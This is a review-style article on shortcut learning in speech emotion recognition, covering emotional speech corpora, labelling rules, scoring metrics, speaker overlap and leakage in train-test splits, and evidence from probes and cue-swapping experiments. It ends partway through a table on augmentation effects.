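# Shortcut learning in speech emotion recognition

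## Emotional speech corpora, classifiers and scores

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the task of predicting an emotion label or rating from a recording of speech. Proposed uses include estimating how satisfied a caller is and helping voice assistants answer in a fitting tone. Most SER systems are built with supervised machine learning. Researchers collect a corpus, which is a set of labelled recordings made or gathered under one procedure. They then fit a classifier to one part of the corpus and score it on another.

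A classifier can score well without having learned much about how emotion sounds. If one speaker supplies most of the angry clips, the classifier can label many of them correctly by recognising that speaker's voice. Such a rule is a shortcut. It works on the training corpus and its test portion, but fails on the same task when the incidental property it relies on changes. The opportunity for shortcuts depends on how people made the recordings and labels, and on what the scores measure.

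### What an emotion label records

SER corpora label emotion in two main ways. A categorical label is a word from a fixed list, such as anger, sadness or neutral. A dimensional label is a position on numerical scales, usually valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to active) and dominance (weak to strong). Dimensional labels can capture differences within a category, such as the difference in arousal between cold anger and hot anger. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection with both kinds of label. Raters choose a category and also mark each scale from 1 to 7, and the average of their marks becomes the dimensional label. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of more than 70 hours of conversation, rated continuously throughout.

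Corpora also differ in whether they label a clip with the emotion the actor was asked to express or the emotion listeners perceived, and the two can differ widely. Livingstone and Russo (2018), in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*, collected ten ratings for every clip in their acted corpus. Listeners who heard only the audio of the spoken clips picked the intended emotion 58% of the time at normal intensity and 67% at strong intensity. For CREMA-D, another acted corpus, *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* gives a figure of 40.9%. A classifier that recovers the intended emotion much more often than listeners do is using something in the recordings that they missed, which may be a real vocal cue or something incidental.

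Listeners disagree about the emotion in a clip, so corpus builders need a rule for turning votes into one label. The majority rule requires an emotion to get more than half of the votes, while the plurality rule requires only that it get more votes than any other emotion. A clip with two votes for frustration, two for anger and one for sadness gets no label under either rule, and most studies drop it. In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) calculated that the majority rule discards 31% of the acted-dialogue corpus IEMOCAP, 36% of CREMA-D and 45% of MSP-Podcast, while the plurality rule discards 25%, 9% and 20% respectively. Chou objects that dropping these clips makes the test set simpler than real speech. The objection seems right, and it applies to most published scores on these corpora.

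### How researchers make the corpora

In the simplest method, actors record a short list of sentences, each in several emotions. For RAVDESS, 24 professional actors spoke two sentences ("Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door") in eight emotions. They performed every emotion except neutral at two intensities, and the team kept two takes of each version, which makes 60 spoken clips per actor. The actors worked through one emotion at a time so that they could stay in the required emotional state.

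CREMA-D contains 7,442 clips from 91 actors, who spoke 12 sentences in six emotions, according to Cao, Cooper and colleagues in *Crowd Sourced Emotional Multimodal Actors Dataset (CREMA-D)*. The Berlin corpus Emo-DB contains 535 recordings from ten actors, who spoke ten German sentences in seven emotions in an anechoic chamber, according to Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) in *Testing Speech Emotion Recognition Machine Learning Models*.

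*An integrated approach for mental health assessment using emotion analysis and scales* describes two popular corpora with very few speakers. SAVEE has 480 clips from four British men. TESS has 2,800 clips from two actresses, who spoke 200 words after the carrier phrase "Say the word" in seven emotions.

Fixed sentences give the experimenter control but lead to exaggerated or stereotyped delivery. In *IEMOCAP*, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) tried to get closer to ordinary talk by recording acted dialogue. Ten actors took part in five sessions, each with one woman and one man. They performed three plays from memory and improvised on eight scenarios. In one scenario, an airline has lost a passenger's luggage and offers $50 for it; the passenger is supposed to be furious and the airline employee neutral. The corpus contains 10,039 speaking turns (5,255 scripted and 4,784 improvised), which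 average 4.5 seconds.

Three raters judged the emotion category of each IEMOCAP turn. They watched the video and took the turns in order, so they could use the speaker's face and the earlier conversation as well as the voice. A classifier that receives only the audio of a single turn has less information than the raters whose votes it must reproduce. Even with this extra information, the raters agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Many studies keep only anger, sadness, neutral and happiness, with excitement merged into happiness, which leaves 5,531 turns.

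Other corpora use speech that nobody scripted for the purpose. MSP-Podcast contains 409 hours of speech from 3,641 identified speakers, cut from 6,007 podcasts into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds. At least five people rated each turn. Most podcast speech is neutral, so its developers used existing emotion recognition models to select clips likely to be emotional before people rated them. Early users worried that this would bias the corpus towards emotional speech that those models could already detect. In response, the developers built a second test set without that step, in which the neutral share rises to about 46% and raters agree less.

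FAU-AIBO contains recordings of 51 German children talking to a robot dog controlled by a hidden operator. Five expert raters labelled the speech word by word. The corpus team then combined the words into 18,216 longer chunks with either two or five classes (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025, *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*). One of these classes is "motherese", the tone that adults use with infants.

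MELD falls between acted and unprompted speech. Its roughly 13,000 utterances come from the television series *Friends*, in which professional actors deliver scripted lines for an audience rather than for an emotion researcher.

| Corpus | Speakers | Speech | Source of the usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS | 2 | one carrier phrase, 200 words | instruction to the actor |
| SAVEE | 4 | fixed sentences | instruction to the actor |
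| Emo-DB | 10 | 10 fixed sentences | instruction to the actor |
| IEMOCAP | 10 | three plays, eight improvised scenarios | votes of raters who saw the video |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 2 fixed sentences | instruction to the actor |
| FAU-AIBO | 51 | children's talk to a robot | judgements of five experts |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 12 fixed sentences | instruction, or listeners' votes |
| MELD | 407 | television dialogue | raters' judgements |
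| MSP-Podcast | 3,641 | podcasts | votes of at least five listeners |

### From waveform to label

A digital recording is a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second in MSP-Podcast, and a classifier has to reduce that list to one label. The older approach uses features that experts designed. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures several quantities in each. The feature set eGeMAPS, for example, covers pitch, loudness, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, and small irregularities in the vibration of the voice. The software either summarises each quantity over the whole clip, for instance by its mean and spread, or keeps the measurements as a sequence of frames. A fairly small neural network then maps the summary or sequence to an emotion.

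From about 2016 researchers also trained networks from scratch on the raw waveform, so that the networks learned their own features. But emotional corpora are small by the standards of deep learning, so since about 2020 researchers have usually used a self-supervised speech model, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM. These models first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, typically by filling in hidden stretches. They turn a recording into a sequence of vectors, and a common method is to average these over time and feed the average to a small classifier. The encoders in the MSP-Podcast baselines have 24 layers and about 310 million parameters, and the classifier on top has two layers. Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on transcribed speech, can also supply the vectors.

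Audio language models, the most recent family of classifiers, join a speech encoder to a large language model. Given a recording and a written question about the speaker's emotion, the model generates a text answer, which the experimenter matches to a label on the list.

### Accuracy, unweighted average recall and macro-F1

Suppose a test set has N clips in K classes. For class k, let nₖ be the number of clips that carry that label, TPₖ the number of those that the classifier gets right, and FPₖ the number of clips from other classes that it wrongly assigns to k. Then:

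- Accuracy = (Σₖ TPₖ) / N
- Recallₖ = TPₖ / nₖ
- Unweighted average recall (UAR) = (1/K) Σₖ Recallₖ
- Precisionₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ)
- F1ₖ = 2 × Precisionₖ × Recallₖ / (Precisionₖ + Recallₖ)
- Macro-F1 = (1/K) Σₖ F1ₖ

Accuracy gives every clip equal weight, so frequent emotions dominate it, whereas UAR and macro-F1 give every class equal weight. The difference is large on natural speech. The second MSP-Podcast test set has 11,668 clips with one of the eight main emotion labels, and 6,793 of them are neutral. A classifier that always predicts "neutral" would have an accuracy of 58%, a UAR of 12.5% (chance level for eight classes) and a macro-F1 of 0.09.

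The usual score for dimensional ratings is the concordance correlation coefficient. For predictions x and ratings y, it equals 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²). It reaches 1 only when the predictions match the ratings in mean and spread as well as in order.

Scores on eight-way classification of natural speech are modest. The WavLM baseline for MSP-Podcast has a macro-F1 of 0.297 and an accuracy of 0.394 on the main test set. Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) ran an open contest on podcast speech, described in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report in *developing a top tier framework in naturalistic conditions challenge* that a single system with a macro-F1 just above 0.4 beat more than 95% of the submissions.

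Newer models have improved scores less than one might expect. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained 43 audio models under the same settings. On four MSP-Podcast emotions, where chance UAR is 0.25, a recurrent network with eGeMAPS features reached 0.491 and the best pretrained model reached 0.609. The pretrained model had an advantage because it had already been trained to predict dimensional ratings on an earlier release of the same corpus. Publication year had almost no correlation with score across the 43 models, although several failed to train at all under the shared settings. On the five-class version of FAU-AIBO, the best UAR was 0.454, compared with 0.382 for the 2009 baseline, even though the team deliberately chose the settings that scored best on the test set.

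### Which recordings go into the test set

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the experimenter divides the data. A random split shuffles all clips and sets some aside for testing. In RAVDESS, the training data then nearly always includes other clips by the test clip's speaker, often including the other take of the same sentence in the same emotion and intensity.

A speaker-independent split rules this out because no test speaker appears in training or validation. Such a test is more informative when the corpus has more speakers. TESS has only two, both women, so a model can only be trained on one and tested on the other. The main MSP-Podcast test set has 465 identified speakers, although some unidentified speakers in the training portion may also appear in the test portion.

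IEMOCAP has no official split. Many researchers hold out one of the five sessions for testing, train on others, and rotate until each session has been the test set (leave-one-session-out). Chou trains on three sessions, tunes on a fourth and tests on the fifth. Others leave out one speaker at a time, which can leave the other speaker from the same conversation in the training data. Under both schemes, the test actors perform the same three plays as the training actors.

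All of these tests are in-domain because the training and test clips come from the same corpus. In cross-corpus testing, which is out-of-domain, the experimenter trains a classifier on one corpus and tests it on another. The label lists must first be reconciled, for instance by keeping four shared emotions and counting IEMOCAP's "excited" as happy.

SER systems often score well in-domain and much worse on other corpora. As early as 2008, Busso and colleagues remarked that recognisers built on acted databases do significantly worse in real-life use. The opposite also happens. The best podcast-trained model of Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues scored a UAR of 0.609 in-domain and 0.806 on Emo-DB, which they attributed to acted emotions being prototypical and therefore easier to recognise. Shortcuts are one explanation for the drops. Derington and colleagues, who ran a battery of tests on seven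 pretrained models, warn that high recall may rest on shortcuts such as the sentiment of the words. But a new corpus also has different raters, different class proportions and sometimes noisier recordings, and any of these could lower the score of a model that had learned only how emotion sounds.

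## What counts as a shortcut, and what shows that a model uses one

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails under more demanding conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to use position. Shape would have fitted the training pictures equally well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape is the right rule only because the people who set the task intended it to be.

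Testing a model on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which of these rules it uses, because every rule would pass. That requires a test in which the cues no longer occur together. In SER, a cue is any property of a recording that a model could use to predict the label, and the intended rule is to judge the emotion from how the speaker sounds. A shortcut relies on an incidental cue instead, so it fails when that cue changes, even though the task stays the same.

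Whether a cue is incidental depends on what the model is for. A call centre that wants to find unhappy customers by any means can treat their words as good evidence, but if a researcher wants a model to measure tone of voice, relying on the words is a shortcut.

The definition also requires more than a low score on unfamiliar data. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, study classifiers that distinguish human speech from synthetic speech. They call the fall in performance "the observable symptom, not the definition" of a shortcut. Several other problems have similar symptoms.

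### Leakage, overfitting, domain shift and disputed labels

Leakage is a fault in the experiment that lets information about the test items reach the model through the split, the preprocessing or duplicated material. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe SER studies in which researchers made altered copies of every clip, for instance by shifting the pitch, before dividing the clips into training and test sets. A test clip could then be a copy of a training clip.

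Leakage often lets a shortcut raise test scores, but it can also have almost no effect. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) compares two leaks in a classifier for Mandarin speech. Putting segments from the same speaker in both the training and test sets raised F1 from 0.628 to 0.856, while scaling the features on pooled training and test data added less than 0.001. A shortcut can also work without leakage. If actors recorded all their angry clips in one noisy room, the rule "noisy means angry" would still work on held-out actors.

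Unlike an overfitted rule, a shortcut still works on held-out clips from the same dataset. Suppose a large network memorises the exact background hiss of each SAVEE clip in its training set, along with the label. It will score close to 100% on those clips and poorly on the rest of SAVEE, so an ordinary held-out test reveals the overfitting.

In ordinary domain shift, such as telephone transmission, the recordings change in a way unrelated to the labels, and the task gets harder for almost any model. Rubio and colleagues found that telephone coding raised the error cost of two synthetic-speech detectors by similar proportions (81% and 68%), although only one of them relied heavily on the silences in its training data.

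Sometimes the labels change while the recordings stay the same. In CREMA-D, listeners who heard only the audio usually failed to identify the emotion that the actor had been asked to express. A classifier that identified every intended emotion correctly would therefore disagree with most of the listeners' judgements and score poorly against them, even though it had not used a shortcut.

### Why the speaker is a hard case

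If every actor in a dataset records every emotion equally often, knowing only who is speaking does not help a model predict the emotion. Accounts of speaker identity as a shortcut are often imprecise about this. For example, Baah-Mensah and Owusu point out that the same actors record every emotion in RAVDESS, Emo-DB and SAVEE, and conclude that a model can memorise an actor's voice instead of learning the emotion.

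To see this, write P(e | s) for the share of speaker s's clips that carry emotion e, and P(s) for that speaker's share of all clips. A classifier that knows only the speaker does best by always naming that speaker's most frequent emotion. Its accuracy is then:

Σₛ P(s) × maxₑ P(e | s)

In TESS, the seven emotions are equally frequent for each speaker, so every P(e | s) is 1/7, and guessing the emotion from the speaker alone is right about 14% of the time. RAVDESS has 4 neutral clips per actor and 8 for each of the seven other emotions, so the best guess is right for 8 of 60 clips, or about 13%. The same guess works equally well for every actor, so knowing the actor doesn't improve accuracy.

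Identity can still help in combination with something else. Take two actors with invented average pitches. Actor A speaks at 120 Hz when neutral and 180 Hz when angry, and actor B at 200 Hz and 260 Hz. Some possible rules do as follows:

| Rule | A neutral (120) | A angry (180) | B neutral (200) | B angry (260) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker only, always "neutral" | right | wrong | right | wrong | 2 of 4 |
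| Angry if above 150 Hz | right | right | wrong | right | 3 of 4 |
| Angry if above 190 Hz | right | wrong | wrong | right | 2 of 4 |
| Angry if above 230 Hz | right | wrong | right | right | 3 of 4 |
| Angry if above 150 Hz for A, 230 Hz for B | right | right | right | right | 4 of 4 |

A single "angry if above" threshold classifies at most three of the four clips correctly, whereas a separate threshold for each actor classifies all four. A network can do this without speaker labels, because it can identify the actor from the timbre of the voice and adjust its threshold.

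The pitch thresholds that separate angry from neutral speech for actors A and B may not work for other speakers. Suppose actor C speaks at 160 Hz when neutral and 220 Hz when angry. Actor A's threshold would label both of C's clips angry, and actor B's would label both neutral.

Using information about the speaker is not a shortcut in itself. In this example, anger always lies 60 Hz above the actor's neutral pitch, so a rule that estimates a speaker's usual pitch and then looks for a rise would get all six clips right. Unlike the memorised thresholds, which cover only A and B, this rule also works for a new speaker if it has some of that person's ordinary speech. Baah-Mensah and Owusu come closer to describing this kind of memorisation later in their paper, where they suggest that a model links an actor's pitch range, resonances and speaking rate directly to emotion labels. Such a model memorises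 how particular people sound in particular emotions.

A classifier given only the speaker's identity would score at chance, so this simple check would make the corpus seem free of the problem. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) deliberately created the same problem in natural language inference, a text task in which a model decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that the two words together indicated the answer but neither did alone. A model given both sentences could get every item right without understanding either, but a model given only one could not exploit the code.

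When each speaker has one fixed label, the largest P(e | s) is 1 for every speaker, so a model can predict the label just by recognising the voice. In depression detection, for example, *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.65% accuracy when the training and test sets share speakers and 58.74% when they do not.

Unscripted emotional speech can fall anywhere between these two cases. If a podcast host is cheerful in nearly every clip, knowing who is speaking helps predict the label. Tsai, Lin and Chou (2025), in *CO-VADA*, trace much of the bias in SER systems to such correlations between speaker characteristics and emotion labels.

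### From correlation to use

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a cue is available in the data, that a model encodes it, and that the model's score depends on it. Researchers offer four main kinds of evidence about shortcuts, and most of this evidence supports only the first or second claim.

The weakest evidence is a correlation between the cue and the label. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties of human and synthetic recordings and found that properties of the non-speech parts, such as the length of the silence before the first word, strongly separated the two classes in the 2019 edition of a standard dataset. This identifies only a candidate shortcut, because the analysis involved no detector and a model trained on that data might rely on something else. A cue that has no correlation with the label on its own may also still be useful in combination with others,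 as the two actors show.

A probe gives some evidence about the model itself. The researcher freezes the network and trains a small classifier to predict the cue from the network's internal features. If the classifier beats chance, the information is present and the model could use it.

A probe can recover information from a model's features even if the model doesn't use that information for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this for natural language inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained a network only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help it choose an answer. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from the network's features with 82.8% accuracy (chance was 50%), compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretraining.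 In a further comparison, replacing pretrained word vectors with random ones cut the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Finding speaker information in a model's features does not show that the model uses it to predict emotion. This is a serious limit in SER, where most systems now start from a pretrained speech model. In *Extracting Speaker and Emotion Information from Self-Supervised Speech Models via Channel-Wise Correlations*, Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues (2022) kept WavLM frozen and trained light classifiers on its features. One classifier picked the right speaker out of 1,251 for up to 98.6% of recordings, and another reached about 71% on four IEMOCAP emotions. WavLM was pretrained without emotion labels, so a speaker probe on its frozen features will succeed whether or not an emotion classifier trained on them uses speaker information. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs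 in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) reports that the features of a finished emotion recogniser can also retain the speaker's identity, so a successful probe of those features does not show that the recogniser relies on it.

The formal definition by Rubio and colleagues requires that the incidental property correlate with the label in the training data and that the model's features encode it. A model could meet both conditions without using the property to make its predictions.

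The third kind of evidence comes from a model that receives only the cue, which in SER could be a transcript, the pauses, or a speaker ID. If this model beats chance on held-out clips, the cue alone predicts the emotion label, and the score indicates how well a model could do by relying on it. A probe can't show this because it doesn't use the emotion labels. But like a probe, a cue-only model doesn't show that the model being examined uses the cue, because it is a separate model.

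A model may not rely on a shortcut that its training data offers. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained one natural language inference (NLI) model on the hypothesis alone and another on both the premise and the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only model got 70% of answers right and the full model 91%, so the full model might have got most of its score from the hypothesis. They then rewrote the premises in 300 examples so that the correct answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would nearly always fail on these. The full model got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% for the sixth, where the correct answer changed from "neither" to "follows".

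That result came from a single model family and does not hold everywhere. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) swapped parts of the input between items in ten datasets. They found that models sometimes do rely on one part of the input, depending mainly on the dataset.

### Changing the cue

Swaps of this sort are the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, because they test the model in question. The ideal is easy to write down. A predictor f is invariant to a cue if

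f(x with cue value c) = f(x with cue value c′)

for any two values of the cue, while the emotion in x stays the same. If the prediction changes, the model uses the cue, provided that the edit altered nothing else that matters.

That condition causes most of the difficulty, because deleting part of an input can produce something unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail only because the input is strange. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues swap parts instead of deleting them. Other researchers remove the cue from the model's internal features. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a useful control for that method, which is to check that removing the cue lowers performance more than removing the same amount of random information.

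Silence is a convenient cue to change because the speech itself can stay the same. Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of noise to the start of every test recording. The error score rose from 0.004 to about 0.27 for a detector trained with the silences intact, and fell from 0.203 to about 0.18 for one whose training often involved trimming them. The rise is about 66-fold, a ratio that exaggerates the change because the starting value was so low. Still, the first detector's large advantage on the original test disappeared once the silences changed.

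The speaker is much harder to change without altering anything else. Voice conversion software can give a recording another person's voice while keeping the words, and *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (2026) uses it to test whether a detector's output changes. But *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) warns that a conversion is a valid test only if it changes the attribute being tested, and ordinary conversion keeps the original accent. Pitch and voice quality also help convey both speaker identity and emotion, so if an SER model changes its answer after a conversion, the software may have altered the emotion. Listeners would have to judge the emotion in the converted clips before anyone could conclude that the model relies on speaker identity.

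Words are easier to make conflict with tone, for instance by having a cheerful voice say something sad. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (2025) found that the spoken language models it tested relied mostly on the words.

To measure how much of a score depends on a cue, we need to compare the score with the cue intact to the score when the cue cannot help. A changed prediction alone does not show this. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) makes this comparison for emotion recognition from EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. In its datasets, people watched videos that each had one fixed emotion label, so a model could get the label by recognising the video.

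One study applied both a probe and a test on unseen videos to several published systems, including MSHCL and CLISA. On a dataset with nine emotions, the probe identified the video from MSHCL's features 25% of the time and from CLISA's 36% of the time, compared with a chance rate below 4%. When the test videos were new to the classifier, MSHCL lost 2 points of accuracy and CLISA lost 26. So large a difference would have been hard to predict from the probe results. Both losses are minimum estimates, because the feature extractors were pretrained on every video, including those used for testing.

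### An experiment with known cues

In most corpora, nobody knows beforehand which shortcuts a model will learn, but researchers can add a known cue to the training data. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes an extreme case from synthetic-speech detection, in which applying MP3 compression to only the human recordings, in both training and test data, reduced the error rate to 0%.

In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes published a subtler version of this experiment in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, using everyday sounds rather than emotional speech. They planted the cues by choosing clips that already contained them, rather than by mixing sounds together. In one training set, every applause clip also contained laughter, and no clip from the other four classes did. A second set was identical except that its applause clips had no laughter.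 They did the same for dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with male speech, and liquids with female speech. Each set had 500 clips per class, including 50 for testing. The classifier was a small network on top of a frozen, pretrained audio model.

The score below is the average of two recalls, one for the target class and one for all other classes taken together, so chance is 0.5.

| Target and planted cue | Trained with cue, tested with it | Trained with cue, tested without it | Trained without cue, tested with it | Trained without cue, tested without it |
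|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned if a model trained with the cue did significantly worse on the test set without it. By that standard, the models learned four of the five shortcuts. The liquid classifier's score fell almost to chance. The dog classifier's score did not depend on the clocks, even though they perfectly predicted dogs in its training data.

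The two test sets contain different target clips, however, and some may be easier than others. The models trained without the cue help check for this. For birds, that model scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so only about half of the 0.176 drop in the bird row can safely count as the effect of the shortcut. For applause, the model trained without laughter did worse on the clips that contained it, so the raw drop probably understates the effect.

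The team also tested whether explanations of the models' decisions would reveal the planted cues to someone who did not know about them. They masked short stretches of each clip to find which ones drove the decision, and kept the most influential tenth. Six audio language models described what remained, and a text model extracted recurring themes for each class, keeping those that at least three of the six agreed on. This procedure identified laughter for the applause classifier, male speech for the car classifier and speaking for the liquid classifier. It produced only "continuous sound" for the bird classifier, and correctly found no clock for the dog classifier.

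The procedure also attributed the themes "beep" and "explosion" to the applause classifier trained without laughter. The team explained the beeps as music cut off abruptly in the clips and the explosions as misidentified applause. A theme found this way is therefore a possible shortcut to test by changing the cue itself.

The method would also be difficult to apply to SER. Masking can isolate laughter and speech because they come and go within a clip, but a speaker's voice runs through every word of an emotional clip, and room noise often runs through all of it, much like the wind that the procedure identified only vaguely.

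## Speaker identity and speaker overlap between training and test data

Researchers cannot easily change the speaker of a clip without also disturbing the emotion, so most evidence about speaker identity as a cue comes from changing how the data is split into training and test sets. They train the same model twice, once with other clips by the test speakers in the training data and once without, and compare the scores. The difference shows how much the model gained from training on the test speakers if nothing else differs between the runs, but in many published comparisons other things do differ.

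### Three routes for information about test speakers

Speaker overlap most commonly comes from splitting clips at random. In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) reviewed recent work on IEMOCAP and found that many papers still divide its ten speakers' clips this way. *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), citing that review, puts the share at half. Comparing scores across papers reveals little about how much the overlap matters, because the papers also use different models and different parts of the corpus. For example, the best accuracy that Antoniou and colleagues list is slightly higher for a speaker-independent split (81.6%) than for a random split (81.2%).

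*EMO-SUPERB* describes another leak, which occurs in recorded dialogue. Conversation partners interrupt each other, so a clip attributed to one speaker often contains some of the other's voice. If a researcher trains on one partner and tests on the other, the training data includes a little of the test speaker's voice. Keeping both partners in the same set prevents this.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of clips to a dataset, can also cause overlap if researchers do it before splitting the data. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns that the test set may then consist mostly of variants of training items. Suppose a researcher makes three altered copies of every clip and then moves a random 20% of the enlarged collection to the test set. The chance that the other three versions of a test item are also in the test set is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of test items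 therefore have a near-duplicate in training, with the same speaker, sentence, performance and label. A model can label these items correctly by matching them to their near-duplicates, even if it cannot recognise anger in another sentence by the same actor.

The remaining route is normalisation, which puts no test clip in the training set. Pepino, Riera and Ferrer (2021), in *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*, trained a small classifier on frozen wav2vec 2.0 features and rescaled each feature x of a clip by speaker s as

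x′ = (x − μₛ) / σₛ

where μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over all of the speaker's recordings, including those in the test set. They compared this with global normalisation, which uses one mean and one standard deviation from the training data for everybody. No test actor appeared in training in either case. On RAVDESS, with two test actors, UAR was 84.3% with speaker normalisation and 75.7% with global normalisation. On IEMOCAP the figures were 67.2% and 65.8%.

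The invented pitches of actors A, B and C show why this helps. After subtracting each actor's average, neutral is always −30 Hz and angry is always +30 Hz, so a single threshold at zero works for everyone. This works only because each average covers one neutral clip and one angry clip. If actor C had supplied only angry clips at 220 Hz, the average would be 220 Hz, and every clip would be at zero after subtraction, exactly on the threshold.

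RAVDESS contains the same mix of emotions for every actor, so a test actor's average is comparable with the training actors' averages. A deployed system would rarely have such a balanced sample of a new user. Pepino and colleagues acknowledge that global normalisation makes fewer assumptions because it does not require further recordings of the test speaker.

### An audit of seven models

Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested how much of the reported accuracy remains without these practices. They took seven model configurations from five papers and ran each on RAVDESS, Emo-DB and SAVEE under two conditions. In the leaked condition, they split the clips at random and used each paper's own augmentation. In the speaker-independent condition, they kept the test, validation and training speakers separate and computed normalisation statistics from the training data alone. They tested on four RAVDESS actors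 at a time and on one speaker at a time in the other two corpora, rotating until every speaker had been tested.

One configuration was the frozen wav2vec 2.0 model of Pepino and colleagues. The others were all trained from scratch and included EmoFormer, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, and three closely related convolutional networks from a single paper. Two of those three add a recurrent layer (an LSTM or a GRU). Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy in the leaked condition, then in the speaker-independent condition.

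| Configuration | Augmented | RAVDESS | Emo-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0, small classifier | no | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention | no | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Transformer on spectrogram images | no | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
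| Convolutional network with LSTM | yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Convolutional network with GRU | yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

Accuracy fell in all 21 pairs of model and corpus, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. It fell least for the frozen wav2vec 2.0 model on Emo-DB and most for the plain convolutional network on SAVEE, to a UAR of 21%, not far above chance (14%). To check a corpus with more speakers, the team also tested EmoFormer on EARS, which has 107 speakers, and accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6%.

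The leaked runs reproduced some of the published figures. The three convolutional networks averaged 92.2% on Emo-DB, compared with 91.9% in the original paper. On RAVDESS they averaged 83.3%, compared with a published 94.0%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute this shortfall to settings they had to guess. They also treat their leaked wav2vec 2.0 result on RAVDESS (84.7%) as reproducing the 84.3% that Pepino and colleagues obtained with speaker normalisation. However, the match may be a coincidence, because the original experiment used a different procedure with no speaker overlap.

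Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that "a substantial majority" of published performance on acted corpora comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. The drops in accuracy on unseen speakers are large enough that random splits can't show how well a model handles new people. The conclusion about speaker recognition is much harder to support, even from the audit's figures. In 14 of the 21 pairs, the model kept more than half of its accuracy on unseen speakers, and in 11 it kept more than half of its accuracy above chance.

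The drop also depends on which emotions are included. Two of the audited papers originally used only four of the seven Emo-DB emotions. When the team repeated those runs, the recurrent network fell from 88.2% to 81.3% and the spectrogram transformer from 80.4% to 77.4%. With all seven emotions, the same two models fell by 19 and 8 points, respectively.

### What else changed in the audit

The audit's two conditions differ in data augmentation as well as speaker overlap. In the leaked condition, four of the seven configurations had altered copies of the same recordings in both training and test data. In the speaker-independent condition, Baah-Mensah and Owusu augmented only the training clips and tested on clean recordings. For those four configurations, the drop therefore reflects the loss of both familiar speakers and near-duplicate recordings.

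The average drops suggest that the near-duplicates matter:

| Corpus | Average drop, four augmented configurations | Average drop, three others |
|---|---|---|
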